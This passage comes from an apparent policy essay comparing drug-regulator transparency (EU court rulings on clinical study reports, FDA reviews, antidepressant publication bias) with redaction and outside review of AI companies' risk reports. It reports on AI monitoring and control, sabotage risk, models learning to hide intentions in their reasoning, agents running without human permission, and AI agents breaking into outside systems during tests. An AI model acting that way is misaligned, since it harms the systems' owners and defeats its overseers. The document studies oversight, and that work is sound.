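3. For an exception to apply, release must be able to harm the protected interest "specifically and actually". The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.
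4. If the exception does apply, EMA asks whether an overriding public interest requires release anyway.
5. If the exception covers only some passages, EMA redacts those and releases the rest.

The order of the third and fourth steps favours the requester, because nobody has to show that the public needs the document unless there is a foreseeable harm.

The courts had let institutions presume that some classes of document were confidential. In a competition investigation, for example, the European Commission may presume this of the whole file, because the rules on those investigations limit who can see it. The drug companies wanted the same presumption for their dossiers. EMA could then have refused a request for a report without examining it, and the requester would have had to show why the presumption should not apply to that report.

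### The interim orders of 2013

The litigation began after EMA adopted Policy 0043 and started releasing study reports on request. AbbVie and InterMune each asked the president of the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to freeze a release until the court could hear the case. To grant a freeze, a judge must find that the company has an arguable case and could suffer harm that a later victory wouldn't undo, but the judge doesn't decide whether the document is confidential.

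According to Roussakis, a university student asked for AbbVie's clinical study reports for academic purposes. AbbVie argued that the reports were commercially confidential and that releasing them before trial would deprive it of an effective remedy. In April 2013 the president agreed that the matter was urgent, because publication would permanently end any confidentiality the reports had.

A rival drug company requested InterMune's reports, and InterMune also won a freeze on their release at first. On appeal that November, the Court of Justice, the EU's higher court, ruled that claiming a violation of fundamental rights wasn't enough to justify a freeze. The judge also had to consider the information's commercial value. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court to examine whether EMA could release part of the information.

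Both companies then settled with EMA. AbbVie and the agency agreed on redacted versions of the company's reports, which suggests that AbbVie could accept partial disclosure. The settlements ended the cases before a court ruled on whether study reports were confidential as a class.

### The General Court's three rulings

The General Court decided the next three cases together in February 2018. RAPS's *EU court backs EMA in trio of transparency cases* reports that the court had suspended the releases in all three while it considered the arguments.

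The first concerned Vantobra, an inhaled antibiotic made by Pari Pharma. Novartis sold a similar product, TOBI Podhaler, as an orphan medicine, meaning one for a rare disease. The EU protects orphan medicines from similar competitors for ten years, unless a competitor shows that its product is clinically superior. Novartis asked for the reports in which EMA's committee had assessed whether the two products were similar and whether Vantobra was superior. Pari argued that the reports would reveal its regulatory strategy, according to LexBlog.

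Pari's claim was unusual because EMA's own committee had written these documents. European Biotechnology's *EU General Court rejects industry's confidentiality claims* reports that the court found the disputed data only refined what was already public, and that Pari hadn't shown how publication would damage its business. Novartis also had an obvious reason to request the documents, since it could hardly judge whether a rival had properly overcome Novartis's protection without seeing the comparison.

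MSD Animal Health's case was about Bravecto, a treatment for fleas and ticks in dogs. EMA planned to release five toxicity studies from the dossier. MSD claimed that a general presumption of confidentiality covered them and marked the parts it considered confidential. It lost because it didn't explain concretely what harm the release would do.

The ruling on Translarna shows the reasoning in most detail. In July 2015 another drug company asked for the report on the main trial behind the approval. EMA told PTC in October and invited its comments. PTC claimed that the whole report was confidential and refused to propose specific redactions. EMA then itself redacted items such as batch numbers, exploratory laboratory tests, the method for measuring the drug's concentration, and references to PTC's discussions with the FDA about the trial's design. In November it decided to release the rest.

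The General Court (2018) held that no general presumption of confidentiality covered the dossier. The approval procedure had closed a year before the request, so release couldn't disrupt it, and nothing in the law on medicines restricted access to the dossier. PTC argued that the law already specifies what EMA must publish, including the public assessment report. The court replied that this was a minimum and didn't make everything else secret. It rejected PTC's other main arguments just as briefly.

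| PTC's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The report would give rivals a road map to approval | PTC's methods were widely known and followed official guidelines, and rivals would still need to run their own trials |
| The whole is more than the sum of its parts | The claim was too vague to show that combining public and unpublished data made something commercially sensitive |
| Rivals could use the report in countries outside the EU | PTC offered no specific argument that the danger was real |
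| EMA had granted only conditional approval, so its decision was still open | Conditional approval ended one procedure, and full approval would be a separate decision based on further studies |
| EMA should have weighed the public interest | It had no need to, because the passages it was releasing weren't confidential |

The judges' answer on the road map is convincing because EMA had already removed the passages on laboratory methods. Their answer on foreign markets is weaker. They reasoned that information that wasn't commercially confidential wouldn't on its own help a rival win approval abroad, but whether it was confidential depended partly on what a rival could do with it there. They also relied on Translarna's ten years of market exclusivity, which applies only in the EU. PTC might have done better by naming a country, describing its rules and identifying the pages a copier could file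 there.

The court never reached the step of weighing PTC's warning about lost confidence against the benefits of release. It inferred from the legislation that EU lawmakers didn't think the approval procedure needed a presumption of confidentiality to work properly.

### The advocate general and the judgments of January 2020

PTC and MSD appealed to the Court of Justice, where an advocate general may publish an independent, non-binding opinion before the judges decide. In September 2019, Advocate General Gerard Hogan sided with the companies. He thought the reports should be presumed confidential because they were expensive to produce, a summary was already public, and a competitor could gain important know-how from them without a significant investment.

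Hogan also took the foreign-market argument seriously. He thought the exception for commercial interests had to be read together with the TRIPS duty to protect test data, and that EU exclusivity gave no protection outside the EU. In Sidley's *Transparency vs. Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information* (2019), the industry's lawyers welcomed this part of the opinion. According to HAI's *A busy week at the Court of Justice*, campaigners feared it would undo years of work on clinical trial transparency.

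The judges didn't follow him. On 22 January 2020 they dismissed both appeals, PTC's as case C-175/18 P and MSD's as C-178/18 P. The press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), sets out four main findings:

- An agency may rely on a presumption of confidentiality for some classes of document, but it doesn't have to. EMA can always examine the individual document instead.
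- A company that objects to release must identify the passages and explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them, so that a court can see how disclosure would foreseeably harm it. A general reference to the risk of misuse won't do.
- The company must give this explanation before EMA decides. The courts judge the decision on what EMA knew at the time, so the witness statements that the companies produced later didn't count.
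- The exception for unfinished decisions didn't apply, even though rivals might apply to sell generics in future. Those applications would lead to separate decisions.

The first finding is narrower than the General Court's, which was that no presumption covered these reports. The higher court said only that EMA didn't have to use one. That left open whether EMA could adopt one if it became less willing to disclose. The subtitle of *We Can Only Presume* (2021), an academic note on the judgments, describes this area of law as "shrouded in mist".

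### What the companies kept

PTC lost its case, but on Stockebrandt's reading, the Court accepted in principle that a rival's use of a report to win approval outside the EU can count as commercial harm, and that the harm needn't be severe. The General Court had referred to information that could "seriously" undermine a company's interests, so the appeal made the test easier to meet on this point. A company that can link particular pages to a particular foreign procedure now has a reasonable argument for redacting them.

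Companies can still keep manufacturing details and many laboratory methods confidential. EMA's guidance at the time also allowed some redactions where a trial had an innovative design.

Companies can also gain time by going to court. The freeze in PTC's case lasted from July 2016 until at least February 2018, a long wait for a competitor planning a trial. The final judgment came more than four years after EMA decided to release the report. Now that the law is clearer, a company that makes only vague claims should find it harder to win such a freeze.

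Stockebrandt considers the burden on companies disproportionate, because the deadlines are so short that they have to assess large amounts of data before any request arrives. PTC had about six weeks between learning of the request and EMA's decision. The complaint is fair for a document that long. But the company knows better than EMA which passages a rival could exploit, and it can mark them while preparing the dossier. EMA's staff also can't make a good case for keeping information confidential if the company won't tell them which information is secret.

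The public interest in reading the Translarna report looks stronger in hindsight. In March 2025 the Commission declined to renew the drug's conditional authorisation after EMA's committee concluded that further studies hadn't confirmed its benefit.

### When the public interest overrides commercial harm

The courts said little about the public-interest override in these cases because the companies did not prove harm. A 2019 case shows how the override works. The General Court ordered the release of toxicity studies on the weedkiller glyphosate, a decision Morvillo examines in *The General Court Orders Disclosure of Glyphosate-related Scientific Studies*. A separate EU regulation treats the public interest as overriding when information relates to emissions into the environment. No such rule covers requests for a medicine's trial data.

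The Court of Justice found an overriding interest without relying on that rule in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*. Two non-profit groups had asked for technical standards on toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the body that sold them. The Court ordered their release because the standards formed part of EU law, and people must be able to read the law that applies to them. This reasoning is unlikely to help someone who wants a clinical study report, since a trial's results don't bind anyone.

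A General Court ruling of July 2024, *Auken v Commission*, matters more for redaction. Members of the European Parliament had asked for the Commission's COVID-19 vaccine contracts and received them with many passages removed. The court partly annulled the Commission's decision, partly because the Commission hadn't shown how wider access to the clauses compensating manufacturers for liability would actually harm the manufacturers' commercial interests. The Commission thus had to justify its redactions to much the same standard that PTC had failed to meet when it opposed a release. The Commission appealed, so anyone relying on the ruling should check the outcome.

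### The American contrast

Companies have to show less under American law. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. The Supreme Court ruled against it and dropped the lower courts' requirement that release must cause substantial competitive harm. The Court held that commercial information is exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act if it is customarily kept secret and the government has given an assurance of privacy, and officials now apply these two conditions. Since 2016 an agency must also foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, but companies can show such harm. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court let the FDA withhold parts of its records on eteplirsen, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because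 release would harm the manufacturer's commercial interests.

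## The view that vetted reviewers should read everything and report in public

The disputes over drug data mostly ended with an agency either releasing a passage or withholding it. Supporters of vetted review want another option for material that could do harm if published. A trusted outsider would read the whole file under agreed conditions, then tell the public whether the conclusions hold and whether the redactions matter.

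A reviewer who has read both the full and redacted versions can often say whether a redaction covers a harmless trade secret or the weakest step in the argument, without revealing the secret. But the public must then trust the reviewer, and the reviewer depends on the company for access unless a law requires it.

### Controlled disclosure of drug data

American legal scholars Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski developed a version of this idea for medicines in their 2021 article *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*. They want the FDA to publish safety and efficacy data on its own initiative, with few redactions. Where open release would threaten patients' privacy or fair competition, researchers would sign a data use agreement to get the data. The agreement can forbid them to identify patients or use the data to win approval for a rival product, and still let them publish their findings.

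Roche's offer did not give the Cochrane reviewers that freedom. Under Morten and Kapczynski's proposal, the regulator, which has no product to protect, would set the terms.

The legal argument depends on what counts as a trade secret, which officials may not disclose without authority. In cases about FDA records, courts have read the term narrowly, as information tied to how a company makes its product. Trial results usually fall into the wider category of confidential commercial information. Morten and Kapczynski argue that the FDA has the power to change its own rules and release these results. A company might still claim that the government had taken its property without compensation, but that claim is weaker if competitors can't use the data.

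Such a contract would also address PTC's worry that rivals might file its Translarna report with foreign regulators, though enforcing it against a company abroad could be difficult. The FDA has not adopted the proposal.

Controlled disclosure lets several research teams read the same data and disagree, as they did over Tamiflu. In vetted reviews of AI, usually only one organisation has read a company's file, so its mistakes are harder to catch.

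### Greenblatt's proposal for AI companies

The fullest proposal for AI is *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He wants each company to publish a risk report containing all the significant evidence about present and near-future catastrophic risk that outsiders wouldn't otherwise have. The report would include incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews and risks that the evidence can't rule out. It wouldn't have to estimate how high the risk is. Ideally, an outside team embedded in the company would write it.

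The company would redact the report under a policy it had already published. That policy should cover only important intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and possibly some very dangerous information. If a deletion hides something readers need in order to judge the risk, the company should flag it. Outside experts with no conflict of interest, whose names are public, would then

- check whether the deletions follow the policy
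- say publicly whether the deletions remove key evidence of risk, and whether each was reasonable
- ask for more information, and say whether they received enough
- give their own view of the risk.

Asking about both compliance and reasonableness makes sense, since a company could follow a bad policy perfectly. Greenblatt also suggests letting several groups with different outlooks review the same report, which would reduce reliance on any one reader.

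Greenblatt prefers risk reports to safety cases partly because a researcher told to write a safety case looks for reasons why the model is safe. The company will probably go ahead even if the case is poor, and it will want the document to make the company look good. He doesn't expect companies to produce safety cases that hold up against the risks that worry him most. Experts also disagree so widely about those risks that he thinks collecting the evidence is more useful than defending one conclusion.

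He considers the objection that developers should have to show that a model is safe, and shouldn't proceed if they can't. The reason given is that evidence will be sparse, and a company can hide bad news or avoid looking for it. Missing evidence counts against a company that must prove safety, but if the company only has to report evidence of risk, readers may take the lack of evidence as a sign that all is well.

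Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs to developers, but he expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults wouldn't lead anyone to take strong action. He thinks companies should admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and should perhaps include a safety case in the risk report for reviewers to criticise. This answers much of the objection, since readers would see the argument beside the evidence against it. But it doesn't settle who stops a company whose argument fails, because a reviewer can't refuse a licence as a nuclear regulator can.

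### Anthropic's rules on redaction and review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted rules with many of the same features in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy is voluntary, took effect on 8 July 2026, and commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July, so readers may want to check for a newer version before relying on a particular clause.

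Anthropic's policy gives four grounds for redaction: legal and contractual obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. They resemble the grounds in AI statutes, but Anthropic says the list is not exhaustive, so the policy is looser than the narrow one Greenblatt wants. The company promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version, but it only "aims" to justify each one briefly and warns that many justifications will be very general. Disclosing a redaction can reveal very little. In its February 2026 report, for example, Anthropic marked a whole appendix as redacted in the contents list without giving its title.

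Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

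A report is significantly redacted if the deletions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the executive responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic set up the Trust to help hold the company to its mission.

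This is a good definition of material redaction, more explicit than anything in the medicines or reactor rules. But review is compulsory only if the report also covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic decides which models qualify. A report on less capable models could therefore omit its most important evidence without compulsory review. The Trust can request a review in any case, but it hadn't done so when Anthropic published its August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

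The company's own staff provide another check. Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version hides too much. Before July, Anthropic's policy was to give the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions.

In a full external review, at least one reviewer sees every section, minus only what Anthropic must remove for legal reasons. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the report's evidence and reasoning, and answers four questions about the redactions:

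1. Scope: what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
3. Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: do any of them bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The materiality question is too narrow. A deleted passage may be the reason the reviewer agrees with Anthropic, and readers need to know that too.

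### What METR has reported about the deletions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, answered the same four questions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR read the text before and after redaction. The deletions concerned how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their data, how the models differed across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each deletion where it occurred, so readers knew that the redactions didn't affect the rest of the text.

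One deletion affected Anthropic's argument that there was no dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, which it had based on a comparison of its models. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic summarised the deleted material in the public version. It was an estimate, given to METR, of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. METR thought it right to withhold the estimate, but said that it was material to the assessment.

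A description like this is much better than a blank, because the reader knows that there is an estimate and which claim depends on it. But METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so the public was relying on METR's account of a figure that Anthropic had supplied.

The same review shows that a reviewer's questions can prompt corrections that reading a fuller version of the report could not. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Greater pressure could teach the model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

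In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found five redactions. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR noted that one of the four contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought it should also have cited its own operational security. METR considered all five defensible and said they had little influence on its conclusions, but thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. A reader without the full text couldn't have made these small corrections.

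The review also reveals a gap in the four questions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and some of the answers led METR to drop or downgrade an objection. For example, Anthropic explained why the model had become less likely to refuse work on AI safety research, and METR withdrew its complaint that the cause was unclear. The public learned that METR was satisfied but not what the explanation was. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these private answers in its report. A review of redactions covers what the company wrote and then deleted, so it can miss what the company never wrote down, a weakness that device summaries share.

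METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report with very different access to information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

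METR also published a long report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This time, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR warning quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check the basis for that important conclusion.

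METR's warning is still useful. Without it, a reader might have thought the argument was thin, or not noticed that anything important was missing. But a vetted reviewer can report only that a deletion is material. If the company won't restore the passage or describe it, the public must either accept the reviewer's conclusion or suspend judgement.

Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been passed. If so, Anthropic's models were "highly capable" under its own definition, and any significantly redacted report on them would need outside review. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether its models meet that definition.

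### One assessment of four companies

When outsiders review a company's report, the company still chooses the topics and makes the argument. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR instead produced its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them.

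METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR therefore controlled its conclusions but not all the evidence it could cite for them.

Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR offered this to get companies to take part, and it may have been necessary. But it means readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew because it disliked what METR was finding. Drug companies in Europe can't withdraw so quietly, because EMA publishes information about withdrawn applications.

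METR was unusually frank about the other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgement subjective. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its findings, but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Its frankness makes the report more credible, though an assessor that needs the companies to take part again has a reason to be gentle with them.

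### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months instead of reading a file the company has prepared. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving them the same access as employees. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, says some severe risks arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally, so testing the finished model shortly before release can't catch them. It cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

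Better access doesn't guarantee a better public account. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers weren't allowed to disclose independently that it had done so. Some earlier reviews had better terms on this point, despite much less access.

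In September, Anthropic engaged METR to investigate incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only by mutual consent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic allowed its staff to share confidential information with METR, which would also see test transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR had less access for its earlier report on the Hugging Face attack. That 91-page report drew on only part of OpenAI's data, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

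On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the methods meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. They will follow models through training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits on access.

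OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This right is modest but valuable, because if a company denies evaluators a document or a system, readers should be able to learn that the verdict doesn't cover it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September, which was to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Apollo's own account supports the criticism, since it describes the access as "scoped". A limited pilot may still lead to something better, and OpenAI had no legal duty to run one.

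### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop publication

METR relies largely on donations, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) thanks its supporters for making the work possible. It has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. This protects it from losing a client over a harsh verdict, but not from losing access to the models. Anthropic's policy forbids reviewers to hold a financial interest in the company. It also says they shouldn't depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue, reputation and success, so a reviewer could still earn much of its income from them.

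Anthropic chooses its reviewers, in consultation with its board and with the Trust's approval. The approval helps, but a company can still avoid nominating its harshest qualified critic. The company's power to choose its reviewers may matter more than whether it pays them. In Britain, a reactor company pays for its assessment but can't choose a different nuclear regulator.

The companies' power over publication has varied a good deal:

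| Review and date of publication | What the reviewers saw | The company's power over the public text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents and answers from staff | Checked it under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report and answers to questions | Could redact or veto it |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Could withhold its own non-public facts or leave silently |
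| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could redact or veto it |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | Could redact it, and reviewers couldn't independently disclose this |
| Automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Could redact it, but METR could disclose this |

Anthropic made no changes to METR's October 2025 reviews or to the review of the misalignment section. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained its model. METR also publicly criticized Anthropic in May 2026, finding that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly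 on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

These examples show that vetted reviewers can criticise a company in public, but not how often a veto, or the fear of one, has kept criticism from being published, because outsiders might never learn of a suppressed review. The terms of the November 2026 review are better because METR could tell readers about the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR wants to move away from general vetoes and limit companies to redacting confidential information.

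Companies reasonably worry that every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the two researchers had to use company devices that never left the building.

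## Do published assessments leave out what would change a reader's mind?

If a regulator's account nearly always supports the conclusion a careful reader would draw from the whole file, outsiders have much less need of the file. The Tamiflu dispute concerned only one drug, so it can't show how often this is true. Researchers have studied the question more widely, but mostly by comparing one public document with another.

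### Gaps in the European reports

*EMA must improve the quality of its clinical trial reports* (Barbui, Baschirotto and Cipriani, 2011) found that EPARs poorly and inconsistently document the results of phase III trials, the large late-stage studies on which approval mainly depends. The paper examined psychiatric drugs, according to *Quality and Quantity of Information in Summary Basis of Decision Documents*, a study of the Canadian equivalent of EPARs, so its finding may not hold for other medicines or for more recent reports. EMA replied a week later that transparency about its scientific discussions had been a priority since 1995 (European Sources Online, *European Medicines Agency responds to criticism over clinical trial reporting*, 2011), but that priority does not rule out poor descriptions of individual trials.

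Such gaps can arise without anyone wanting to hide something. Health Canada, which drew on the EPAR in designing its own documents, admitted that the quality of those documents varied. It attributed this to the quality of the underlying review, the skill of the technical writer and the nature of the drug.

*Clinical evidence for orphan medicinal products* tried to appraise the main trials of drugs for rare diseases from the EPARs. The reports on nine trials were too concise to appraise them. Other reports lacked a description of the patients, or the size of an effect and its margin of error. The researchers warn that a reader may mistake a badly described trial for a badly designed one, so an omission can also make a drug look worse than it is.

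*An update on the clinical evidence that supports biosimilar approvals in Europe* found that newer reports were more detailed than older ones, and that nearly all of them had a table of the phase III results. Some still didn't justify the equivalence margin, the largest difference from the original medicine at which a copy counts as equivalent. Without that justification, a reader can't tell whether the copy passed a demanding test. The trial's registration number, which would help an outsider look for more information, was often missing or wrong.

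A reader may also have all the facts and still not see how the committee reached its decision. EPARs describe the favourable and unfavourable effects and the uncertainties about each, but *Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?* found no explicit record of how much weight the committee gave each one.

The reports do contain a good deal about uncertainty. *A Natural Language Processing Approach towards Harmonized Communication of Uncertainties* (2024), a study with Utrecht University and the Dutch and Swedish medicines agencies, extracted every sentence from the sections on uncertainties in 553 EPARs for medicines dating from July 2010 to December 2022. This yielded 13,105 sentences, or about 24 per report. A language model sorted them by meaning into 26 clusters, two of which the researchers discarded as noise.

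One study was meant to help regulators describe uncertainties in a uniform way, because the sections on uncertainty in EMA's assessments can differ substantially in wording, length and detail. It didn't measure whether this variation misleads anyone, and its method couldn't find doubts that an assessor had left out. *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*, a later study of cancer drugs, sought a standard structure for the same sections because EMA had no detailed guidance on how to write them.

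### What reaches doctors and patients

Most people learn about a medicine from something much shorter than an EPAR. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* (Davis, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) examined the 29 cancer drugs first authorised in the EU between 2017 and 2019, for 32 uses. It compared each EPAR with EMA's public overview and with two texts that the company drafts and EMA approves: the prescribing information for doctors and the leaflet in the package.

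In the EPARs, EMA's assessors raised concerns about the evidence for 31 of the 32 uses. For eight uses, they couldn't agree that the benefits outweighed the risks. For 23, there was no evidence that the drug extended life or improved quality of life, and approval was based on substitute measures such as tumour shrinkage. The table shows the number of uses for which each text gave this information.

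| Information | Prescribing information | Public overview | Package leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate account of the main studies' design | 31 | 24 | 0 |
| Complete account of benefit on the studies' main measures | 31 | 24 | 0 |
| Whether there was evidence of longer survival | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Whether there was evidence of better quality of life | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In all four cases where the overview addressed survival, the drug had prolonged it. For 25 uses without evidence of longer survival, the overview didn't mention that this evidence was missing. The assessors' concerns about the studies rarely appeared in any of the three texts.

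Davis and colleagues also judged seven overviews potentially misleading. The main trial of atezolizumab (Tecentriq) in previously treated bladder and urinary tract cancer failed to show that the drug extended life. The overview said that patients on it lived "slightly longer", for 8.6 months compared with 8, but added that chance could explain the difference. Ropeginterferon alfa-2b (Besremi), for a blood disorder, failed on its trial's planned main measure. It succeeded on another only after the permitted margin was widened from 10% to 20%. The EPAR explains this, but neither the prescribing information nor the overview does.

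The package leaflets gave no results, which EU law allows. Nearly all of them described how the drug works, with phrases about destroying cancer cells or helping the immune system fight them. A patient could easily take that to mean the treatment is effective.

On this evidence, a patient who reads only the short texts will miss most of what worried the assessors. But Davis and colleagues treated the EPAR as the standard of accuracy, so they couldn't detect anything the EPAR itself omits. They point out that EMA could change the template for its overviews without new legislation.

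### American reviews and the medical journals

Regulators look much more candid when compared with medical journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants to identify 74 trials with 12,564 patients. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, and must specify its methods of analysis in advance. It therefore can't easily drop a failed trial from the file or choose a new main outcome after seeing the results.

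Turner and colleagues then searched for a journal article on each trial and compared the article's most prominent result with the FDA's verdict. Of the 38 trials the FDA had judged positive, 37 were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only 3 were reported in line with the FDA's verdict. A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, whereas the FDA had judged 51% positive. Nine of the 11 misleading articles omitted the planned main result.

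The researchers also calculated how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They used an effect size called Hedges's *g*, the difference between the average scores on drug and placebo divided by the pooled standard deviation:

*g* = (mean improvement on drug − mean improvement on placebo) / pooled standard deviation

The FDA's data gave 0.31 and the journals 0.41, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, it ranged from 11% to 69%.

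*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Positive trials published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials published in agreement with the FDA | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
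| Effect size from FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size from journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The later paper counts the older group slightly differently, with 4 of 37 non-positive trials reported openly. Either way, the journals' reporting improved. For the two newest drugs, journals reported every trial in line with the FDA's judgement. The remaining inflation of 0.05 also depends on which doses the analysis includes. When Turner and colleagues kept only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, both sources gave 0.33. That restriction favours successful results, because the FDA chooses the approved doses largely by how well they did in the trials.

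Even an article that reports a failed result can mislead. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, an analysis of 105 antidepressant trials that include the original 74, found five articles that reported negative results but had abstracts concluding that the treatment was effective.

Turner's two studies are the best evidence here that a regulator's own account is worth publishing, because they cover whole groups of drugs, not just ones that had already attracted suspicion. But the reviews of the eight older drugs in the 2008 study weren't on the FDA's website, and colleagues had obtained them through freedom of information requests. Both studies also used the FDA's reviews as the standard, so they don't show what material in the company's file those reviews left out.

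### The FDA's integrated review

The FDA has since changed the kind of document this research depends on. In June 2019 it announced that it would replace the separate reviews by each discipline with an integrated review, written jointly by clinicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and toxicologists. The integrated review has an executive summary, a joint assessment organised around the main issues, and appendices with further analyses. The agency planned to use it for all drugs with new active ingredients by the end of 2021, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Doc*.

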